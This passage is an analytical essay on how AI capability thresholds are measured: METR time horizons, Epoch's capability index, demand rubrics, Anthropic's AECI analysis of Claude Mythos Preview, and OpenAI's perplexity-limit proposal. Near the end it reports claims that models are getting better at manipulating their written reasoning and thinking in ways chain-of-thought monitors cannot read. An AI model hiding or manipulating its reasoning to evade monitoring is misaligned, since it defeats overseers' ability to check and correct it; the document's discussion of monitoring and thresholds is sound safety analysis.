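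METR needed the new tasks because few tasks in its old suite were still difficult. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. However, METR (2026) acknowledged that adding tasks to an earlier suite slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

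Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled humans they tested on coding and optimization. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but are still weak on some of them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers have to make judgments like these all the time, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do 27 hours of research.

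AI time horizons may be much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with what OpenAI and Google reported about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may account for part of the gap. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would amount to 18 months of progress, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

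### Whose hours

The number of hours also depends on which humans METR times. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

This makes the time horizon a natural way to define "equivalent to an entry-level researcher". A framework could define this as completing 80% of self-contained research-engineering tasks that take a new hire a week. That definition would cover only part of the job. METR points out that most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score, and that horizons differ greatly between fields.

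If METR had timed maintainers instead, and they had done every task five times as fast, all horizons would be five times shorter. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach any given horizon about 8 months later. If the maintainers had been 18 times as fast, the delay would be 15 months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28–47%. The trend is therefore more reliable than any individual horizon estimate, but a cut score has to be set at a specific number of hours.

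### Hours of work and amounts of ability

Hours measure task length on a ratio scale, but that doesn't make them a ratio scale of ability, so a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable.

Lewis shows what would follow if equal differences in time horizon were equal differences in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a published 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so this one update would have added more ability than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. The midpoint in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 would be roughly o3. Choosing another unit or zero point wouldn't change these comparisons.

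Lewis admits that the Opus example may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, and the gain would be only 25 minutes at the bottom of its interval. On the 80% horizon, the step to Opus 4.6 was 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the step from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 was also larger than all earlier progress, on both horizons and with narrower intervals.

Taking logarithms removes the oddity. The horizon doubles 1.3 times between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 8.2 times between one minute and Opus 4.5. Lewis also argues for logarithms on psychological grounds. The time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability, and a more able person finishes in a roughly constant fraction of the time a less able person takes. A novice might need weeks with the textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers in minutes, but we would hesitate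 to call the student a thousand times better at mathematics. If human times follow this pattern, exponential growth in horizons means steady growth in ability.

Lewis takes seriously the reply that time is what matters in practice. Employers pay for labor by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long is plausibly worth twice as much. Hours measure how much work a user can hand over, while their logarithm is probably closer to skill. As with θ and strength, the choice between them affects estimates of how much progress remains before a model reaches a cut score, but not whether it has reached it.

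Equal steps in the logarithm of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models, using a curve instead of a straight line to relate the logarithm of human time to AI difficulty. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted more accurately than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

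When AI difficulty was allowed to differ from human time, the horizons of some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside their confidence intervals. METR (2026) had considered this relatively unlikely in a note on its modeling assumptions. Nobody knows whether the curve relating AI difficulty to human time has another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours, so a developer who sets an alert at a tenth of the final horizon can't assume it will give as much warning as it would have lower on the scale.

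Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities from their own model, without converting them to hours. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, and closer to them than the corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore represent ability well but have somewhat inaccurate labels in hours.

### Human experts on the capability index

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to place human experts on the ECI. Such a mapping could give a number to a phrase like "performs at the level of a domain expert".

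In principle the calculation is simple. If a group of people scores *s* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope α, its position on the index is

*C* = *D* + ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/α.

When the same people take more than one benchmark, their scores can put them at different positions on the scale. Suppose a group of experts scored 80% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult but differ in slope. Their WeirdML score would put them at 163 and their ARC-AGI score at 152. An AI model at 152 should score 63% on WeirdML, so the experts' results wouldn't fit the pattern that Epoch AI found in models. At the recent pace of 15.5 points a year, models would reach the lower position about eight months before the higher one.

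Averaging the positions would produce a single tier, but it would depend on which benchmarks the experts had taken. A developer could avoid this by stating the tier as a range or by defining it on benchmarks from the field the threshold covers.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues describe what each task requires instead of timing people. They wrote 18 rubrics, of which 11 cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning and 5 cover fields of knowledge. The other 2 cover how unusual a task is and how much material it contains. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a description and three example tasks for every level.

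One of their examples is a test of social understanding. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The test might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers gave the same questions to 15 language models. To find a model's ability on one rubric, they plotted its success rate against the level of demand and found the level at which it succeeds half the time. The results for all 18 rubrics form the model's ability profile. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four rubrics and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we can predict that the model will fail and attribute the failure to the second rubric, where its ability is below the task's demand.

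These levels don't depend on which other models took the test, whereas an ECI score can change when Epoch AI refits its data. A cut score at level 4 would stay fixed as long as the developer froze the rubrics and the model that applies them.

The ratings are also meant to predict success on individual questions, which an average score does badly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but we can't tell from that score whether it will solve a particular easy or hard problem. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on each question's demand levels and how easily it could be guessed. It did better than predictors based on numerical representations of the text or on fine-tuned language models, especially for tasks and benchmarks not in its training data.

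Safety testers often can't let anyone carry out the dangerous task itself, but they could rate the demands of each step in a weapons procedure and compare the ratings with what a novice can do. The model would have to meet the demands that the novice can't, so "meaningful assistance" could be defined as meeting those demands. However, beating other predictors on text questions is only weak evidence that the ratings would predict success in a laboratory.

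### Levels tied to the world's population

A level of 4 is easier to interpret if we know how many people could reach it. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define the level of a question as

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*),

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in 100,000 can answer is at level 5.

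Nobody has tested a sample of all humanity, so the researchers started from published results of school and reasoning tests, such as PISA. They gave a language model a question, a description of the people who had answered it and their success rate, and asked it to estimate the rate for the whole world. As a check, they had it predict full-sample results from subgroup results. With the best prompts, the errors were low and the predictions mostly preserved the order of difficulty. This supports extrapolation among people who sit such tests, but is weaker evidence for extrapolation to the rest of the world.

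They also estimated *B* separately for each capability. On the recalibrated scales, current AI models rank higher relative to humans on knowledge than on other capabilities.

This kind of scale suits thresholds that mention scarce expertise. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is met only if a model can stand in for one of perhaps hundreds of specialists. A task that 500 of the world's 8 billion people could do, or 1 in 16 million, is at level 7.2 when *B* is 10. School tests provide almost no information about level 7. Rarity also depends on what people choose to learn. Few people can read an obscure language, but a model trained on its texts may read it easily. The scale also ends at about 9.9, the level of a task that only one living person can do.

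Romero and colleagues call the levels a ratio scale. This is formally reasonable, because zero means that everyone succeeds and changing the base *B* only multiplies every level by a constant. But level 4 is twice level 2 only in logarithms. With a base of 10, success at level 4 is a hundred times rarer than at level 2 (one in 10,000 rather than one in 100). We therefore have to choose between rarity and its logarithm, just as we do between hours and their logarithms.

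They also say the original rubrics were designed so that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success. This can't be literally true of a model that fails hard tasks. If its log-odds were 2 at level 1, they would be 1 at level 2 and 0.5 at level 4. Its success rate would never fall to 50%, so there would be no ability level to read off.

### Difficulty in bits

Scales based on people can't distinguish between tasks that nobody can do. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) instead derives difficulty from the rule that generates the answer. The test taker continues a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy.

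The measure is a version of Levin complexity, which adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run, and uses the program with the lowest total. Here the program is a prompt in ordinary language, and a small language model runs it. Predictable words add few bits to the prompt's length; a word to which the model assigns a probability of one in eight adds 3. If the whole prompt comes to 40 bits and the model generates 1,024 tokens to produce the answer, the difficulty is 40 + 10 = 50 bits. A systematic search for the rule would take up to about 2⁵⁰ steps, and each extra bit doubles that number.

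The test also requires each sequence to have only one defensible continuation. This excludes a, b, b, c, c, which could continue with another c if the rule is to write the *n*th letter *n* times, or with d if every letter after the first appears twice.

Because the examiner starts from the rule, they can certify a question and estimate its difficulty before any model can solve it. Across 12 models, questions with more bits had lower success rates (a rank correlation of −0.79), and the models' abilities in bits correlated with their ECI scores at 0.76. The certified questions extended about 190 bits beyond the strongest model. A developer could therefore set a cut score well above the current frontier, for example to define "finds hidden patterns that no earlier model could find". That score would work as a trigger for more testing, but it would be a poor definition of a weapons threshold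 because nobody can express the difficulty of growing a virus as the length of a prompt.

Hernández-Orallo also claims a ratio scale, but the claim is plausible only with a fixed reference model. In the underlying theory, switching computers can change each item's complexity by any amount up to a constant, which may be large. Even if the switch added the same 20 bits to every item, complexities of 50 and 100 bits would become 70 and 120, and the second would no longer be twice the first. The measured difficulty is also an upper limit, because an undiscovered prompt may give a lower value.

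### When humans and AI find different tasks hard

We use a phrase like "equivalent to an entry-level researcher" to infer many abilities from a few test results. The inference works if the tasks that are easy for such a researcher are also easy for the model. If the order of difficulty is different for AI models than for humans, a model can reach the researcher's level on average and still fail at things any researcher can do.

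In METR's model, such a mismatch flattens the slope. With a β of 0.6, an AI model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours. With a β of 0.1, its 80% horizon is two seconds, and it has a 43% chance of completing tasks that take people 64 hours. We can calculate a horizon in both cases, but the second is almost useless for predicting which tasks the AI can do.

Nguyen and Fithian find that the time humans take on a task predicts AI success well across METR's software tasks as a whole. They also cite work in which it did not, including METR's study of video understanding and a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When human time is a poor predictor, a developer can't translate the ability scale into human terms, but the scale can still be useful because the same tasks may be hard for different models. Lewis imagines a bat scientist who considers human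 abilities uneven, with "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

The mismatch can hide a danger when setting a safety threshold. Suppose a project needs a design that takes an expert 200 hours and a check that takes 2 hours, and a model has a time horizon of 40 hours. The developer would expect the model to manage the check but fail at the design. If it can instead do the design but not the check, a malicious user needs only two hours of an expert's time. Mythos Preview roughly fit this profile, as it was strong at designing biological sequences but weak at judging whether plans were feasible.

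Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans. If the points scatter widely or the curve is flat, a developer should test the critical steps directly instead of relying on the time horizon.

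## A capability index in a real threshold decision

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. The fear is that models could speed up the development of their successors, creating a feedback loop. Under the version in force in April 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. To check for a doubling, Anthropic used an item response index of general capability and a test for acceleration adapted from the work of the researchers who developed the ECI.

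### A test with many false alarms

Ho and colleagues count an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio, the later growth rate divided by the earlier one, exceeds a set cutoff. They tested this rule on simulated data, where they knew the true growth rates. In a typical run, 600 models appear over ten years, and capability rises by about 0.55 units a year until a chosen date, when the pace doubles. Each model has scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the method must detect the acceleration from these noisy scores alone.

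With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months if all models accelerated. Detection took about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest. The size of the acceleration hardly affected detection time, and the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

The false alarm rate averages 38% but ranges from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. False alarms may partly explain the quick detections, because a test that often goes off for no reason will also often go off soon after a real change. If there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated and the test never misses an acceleration, an alarm raises that chance to only 40% at the average false alarm rate. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation,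 which seems right.

### Anthropic's version of the index

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which adapts Epoch AI's code and uses the same curve as the public index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both internal and public benchmarks, so the two sets of scores are only weakly linked, and AECI scores are not comparable with scores on the public index.

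Anthropic treats each configuration of a model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as a separate model. Only the highest-scoring configuration counts toward the trend, and only if it advances the company's frontier, so the trend before Mythos Preview is based on just eight models. The simulations had 60 new models a year, so their detection times don't apply here.

The scores are also imprecise at the top of the scale, because most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview and give little information about its ability. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

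These intervals are probably too narrow. If the index were a simple average of independent benchmark results, scores from random 80% subsets would vary only half as much as scores from entirely new sets of benchmarks. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, the intervals should be about twice as wide. They also don't include the effect of choosing different kinds of benchmark. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

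### One model and three slope ratios

Ho and colleagues estimated the trend's breakpoint from the data. Anthropic instead tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The ratio is lowest with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and highest with the break at Claude Opus 4.6, where growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4. If Anthropic had set the cutoff at 2, the result would have depended on which breakpoint it chose.

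The highest ratio depends almost entirely on the score and announcement date of Mythos Preview, the only model after Opus 4.6 in that calculation. Anthropic announced it two months after Opus 4.6. If the company had announced the same model after four months, the later slope would have been half as steep and the ratio about 2.1.

Anthropic repeated the analysis without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models. It describes the ratio as relatively stable but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. It also refitted the index as of each earlier release date to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This is a good way to estimate the false alarm rate on Anthropic's own history, but Anthropic doesn't report that rate.

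There is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend than that the trend had become steeper. Anthropic later put the model 5.8 points above a line through its earlier frontier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. One model isn't enough to tell whether its successors will move further above the line or stay the same distance above it.

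### Why Anthropic judged the threshold not crossed

Anthropic's main evidence came from its own use of the model. Staff got access to an early version on February 24. The Responsible Scaling Officer judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Automated research tasks could no longer help rule out the capability, because the model beat the human baselines on nearly all of them.

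This evidence is mostly about replacing researchers. A model might also double the pace of progress without replacing anyone, so Anthropic gave four reasons to think the bend did not reflect such an acceleration.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI. The company considers this its most direct evidence. If the conclusion is right, those gains don't count toward the threshold, which covers only acceleration that AI causes. But outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic keeps the details of the research secret, although it gave external reviewers more information. People may also misjudge how much a tool they use every day contributed to their work.

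Anthropic also pointed out that the measurement is backward-looking. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from older models, whereas the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview can do for its successors. This is a strong reason not to treat the bend as proof of a crossing, or a steady trend as proof of safety. The index could have shown no bend even if Mythos Preview was about to double the pace of research. Evidence about a model's own contribution arrives only with later models, after the company has been using the model for months. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, so it can't rely on this index alone.

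Anthropic staff estimated how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity compared with having no AI, and the geometric mean was about 4×. But research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than 2×. It thought that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40×.

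The survey is a weak basis for this. It was an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Respondents chose from fixed options, and the question included an example of a 1.25× gain, which may have anchored their answers. It asked about core projects, so it may have missed effects on planning and coordination. Anthropic later warned against relying on quick reactions to such a question, partly because employees now do different work than they did when models were weaker.

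Converting productivity into progress adds even more uncertainty. Suppose progress speeds up by *u*^ε when productivity rises by a factor of *u*. Anthropic estimates that doubling progress takes a gain of 40×, which implies ε = ln 2/ln 40 ≈ 0.19, so the 4× gain that staff reported would speed up progress by only 1.3×. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a 4× gain would speed up progress by about 1.75×, which implies ε ≈ 0.40. Progress would then double at a gain of 5.6×, which is 40% higher than staff reported, rather than the ten times higher that Anthropic's estimate requires.

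Finally, Anthropic investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. This is useful evidence against the most dramatic claims. But the company acknowledges that it followed up only on positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that people had overlooked.

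Together, these reasons make it plausible that the bend had a human cause. They are less convincing about how much Mythos Preview would speed up later research, because that estimate depends on an informal poll and a disputed conversion. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### The trend after Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon to be much evidence of what Mythos Preview could contribute. It scored 1.0 point above the old trend, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. The next version, Opus 4.8, was also on the old trend.

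Claude Mythos 5, which shares its weights with the general release Claude Fable 5, was a better test of whether the trend had become steeper. In June, Anthropic scored it at 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points in 63 days works out to 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the rate before Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend upward without making it steeper.

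The conclusion fits the data, but two months is too short to distinguish the old pace from double that pace. The expected gain over that time was 2.3 points at the old pace and 4.7 at double, while Mythos 5's 95% interval extends about 4 points to either side. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference between the two paces would take about four and a half months to exceed the margin of error. If the true intervals are twice as wide, it would take about nine months.

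The next frontier result was for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic scored at 162.1, nominally the highest score so far. Anthropic noted that it was the first Opus model above the old trend. This counts somewhat against the idea that Mythos Preview jumped ahead only because it belonged to a new, larger class of model, as leaked information had suggested. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive".

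On September 1, Anthropic reported a score of 162.0 for Claude Mythos 5.1. It concluded that the evidence pointed to a one-time jump in April and not to a lasting acceleration. The company refits the whole index for each report, so the scores of older models had changed as well:

| Model | Score in June | Score in the Opus 5 report | Score in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.9 | Not given | Not given |
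| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not yet released | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not yet released | Not yet released | 162.0 |

On the September scores, growth from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 was about 11 points a year, slightly below the old trend. Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points, equivalent to seven weeks of progress at the old rate, even though the model had not changed. Anthropic notes that such shifts are well within its error bars. They would still matter to a company with a cut score of 161, because Mythos 5 would have crossed it in June and been below it in September.

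The way Anthropic used the measure changed too. In April it published slope ratios. From June onward it mainly compared each new model's distance from the trend before Mythos Preview, and gave no new ratio. Nor did it apply a consistent rule about which models count. It left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation as a non-frontier model, despite its record score, because the score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. Yet Mythos 5 had counted as a frontier model although its interval overlapped with that of Mythos Preview, and in September Anthropic called Opus 5 "our previous frontier". (For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported on AI research without a section on the index.)

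The threshold's two conditions stayed much the same, though Anthropic now specified that a replacement for its researchers could cost up to five times as much. It also now described the acceleration it was looking for as "sustained". That word reasonably describes a feedback loop and excludes a one-time jump like the one in April, but it means that Anthropic can't confirm a crossing of this kind until the faster pace has lasted for some time.

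### When a steady trend hides AI's contribution

Anthropic treats the index as a rule-out test, reasoning that AI can't be causing an acceleration if general capability isn't accelerating. This works only if everything else that drives progress stays the same. Research may get harder as people use up the easier ideas, and AI could make up for the slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its former pace without AI, and AI restores it, the slope ratio is 1 even though progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI.

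Something like this may already be happening on a smaller scale. In September, Anthropic said that its use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress, but that it saw no clear signs of progress accelerating dramatically. A threshold that refers to doubling the pace should therefore specify whether the baseline is the pace in an earlier period, which an index can measure, or the pace without AI, which it can't. To estimate the pace without AI, a company could randomly assign some projects to proceed without its newest model. This would be expensive, but it would directly test the model's effect on the pace.

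The choice of earlier period also matters. In Ho and colleagues' data, the leading models' growth rate had already risen by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. Anthropic's trend begins at about that time, with Claude 3 Opus. A company that compared today's pace with the years before 2024 might be close to declaring that the pace had doubled, even without any new acceleration.

Anthropic has also started using a test closer to the work in question. In CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much higher. No model it reported, including Mythos 5.1, reached that level. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1, and in an earlier run Mythos Preview had scored higher than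 Mythos 5. Both results reverse the models' order on the AECI, so a new high on that index doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at this kind of research work.

METR's outside assessments supported Anthropic's verdicts but were not conclusive. In June, it tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It considered the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance and thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Its view is therefore only partly independent of the evidence behind the AECI.

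The size of the original jump is also disputed. Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and got a less impressive result, but at least one of the older scores in that conversion doesn't match Epoch AI's figure. Anthropic may optimize its models more for the internal benchmarks that make up most of its index. This would inflate its scores relative to other developers' scores, but would bend the trend only if the company had started doing it more.

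### A general index and a cyber index

Anthropic's most restrictive decision about Mythos Preview was to withhold it from general release because of its hacking ability. This decision did not involve the AECI or a formal threshold, and Anthropic states that its scaling policy did not require it. Anthropic did use the AECI to assess a formal threshold for a less specific danger, and judged that the model had not crossed it.

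An index limited to cybersecurity is more informative about cyber danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that the version of Mythos Preview released to partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). An earlier version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some people thought the two models were equally good at hacking.

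A model's lead over the trend is easier to compare between indexes in months than in points, because changing an index's unit or zero doesn't change the number of months. The number of months still depends on the trend being straight, which requires the index to have equal intervals. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's general index and seven on the cyber index. These estimates are too uncertain to show that its hacking ability had moved further ahead than its general capability. But a safety team could learn only from the cyber index that hacking was one of the abilities that had jumped.

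Most of the benchmarks in the cyber index measure how well models exploit known weaknesses in software. Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for discovering weaknesses in source code, so the index can't show how much that ability improved. At 21 notable organizations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them, so the rise may reflect more searching as well as a better model.

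The cyber index was also late. Epoch AI published its estimate on June 11, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the model with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, and the gap between the two became clear only after harder ones, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out. To get an earlier warning, Anthropic would have needed those harder tests before it trained Mythos Preview.

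### Rules that Anthropic could have fixed in advance

Anthropic introduced the slope ratio in the same document as its first result, and had not announced a cutoff beforehand. Its published figures show what several simple rules would have done:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The slope has at least doubled, with the break at Opus 4.5 | No alert in April: the ratio is 1.86 |
| The slope has at least doubled, with the break at Opus 4.6 | Alert in April: the ratio is 4.3 |
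| A model is at least three months ahead of the earlier trend | Alert in April: Mythos Preview is about five months ahead |
| Growth after Mythos Preview is at least twice the earlier 13.6 points a year | No alert: the rate is 13.8 in June and about 11 in September |

The three-months-ahead rule does not require choosing a breakpoint, and Opus 4.7, which was less than one month ahead, would not have triggered it. However, later models have stayed above the old line, so the alert would still be on in September even if progress had returned to its earlier pace. The developer would have to reset the trend after investigating, and would need a rule for that too.

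The growth rule comes closest to measuring the feared feedback loop, but it takes the longest to produce a result. If the pace of progress had doubled on April 7, then by September 1, when Anthropic reported on Mythos 5.1, models would have made as much progress in 147 days as the old rate would have produced in nearly ten months.

None of these rules would have given much lead time. A feedback loop would start with use inside the company, so the earliest opportunity was to score Mythos Preview before February 24, when staff began using an early version. An alert on April 7 would have come six weeks later and prompted an investigation into the cause of the jump, which Anthropic carried out anyway. But fixing the rule in advance would have committed Anthropic to a breakpoint, a list of benchmarks and a definition of a frontier model before it knew which choices would produce an alert.

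## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit

Anthropic could not place Mythos Preview on its index until the model could take benchmark tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants laboratories to limit their models by pretraining loss, which is available earlier in development. A language model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining. Later it practices tasks such as programming through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it gets rewards for success. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text before RL begins.

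### Loss and perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Cross-entropy loss is the average, over all *N* tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability *p*ᵢ that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

Perplexity is *e*^loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.16. The model is about as uncertain as it would be choosing among three equally likely tokens. The last token contributes half of the total, because the negative logarithm is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that occurs.

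As a measure of prediction, loss is on a ratio scale, because it is zero when the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and switching from natural to base-2 logarithms only multiplies it by 1.44. A cut score on loss is equivalent to a cut score on perplexity, because perplexity always rises with loss.

No model can reach a loss of zero, though, because nobody can predict every word of a new text. If the lowest achievable loss on some text were 0.6, a model that went from 0.76 to 0.73 would have removed 19% of its avoidable loss, although its total loss would have fallen by only 4%. Loss also isn't linear in ability or danger. On some of the exams Du and colleagues studied, scores didn't improve until the loss fell to a certain level.

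Loss per token also depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Two models with the same total loss of 1,200 on a passage predict it equally well, but if one divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.96 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but not the effect of choosing an easier or harder text.

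### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore considers progress in prediction the key to understanding progress in AI, and wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own private code. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff explaining that a model can't have memorized this code, so a low loss on it reflects real skill at prediction.

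OpenAI's losses fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that fluent conversation came with these declines, followed by expert-level cybersecurity and, most recently, results on open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He says that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

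He proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other AI systems check the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

In September, Pachocki (2026) had argued in *An Alien Mind* that a successor was needed because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining was making them much smarter even without written reasoning. If lower pretraining loss lets models do more thinking that nobody can read, it makes sense to hold loss steady until developers have another way to monitor them.

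A capability threshold starts from a particular harm. A threshold for biological weapons, for example, is useful only if someone has thought of that danger and built tests for it. Pachocki's limit doesn't start from a particular harm, so it would also apply to dangers that nobody has anticipated, but nobody can say what a model just past it would be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a remark by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale.

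*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as the suggested measure. Pachocki had not said where the first limit should be or when it should start, and the range of 0.68 to 0.7 is a forecast rather than a proposed cut score.

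### How soon models could reach the range

The time left depends on which part of OpenAI's curve a forecaster extends. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

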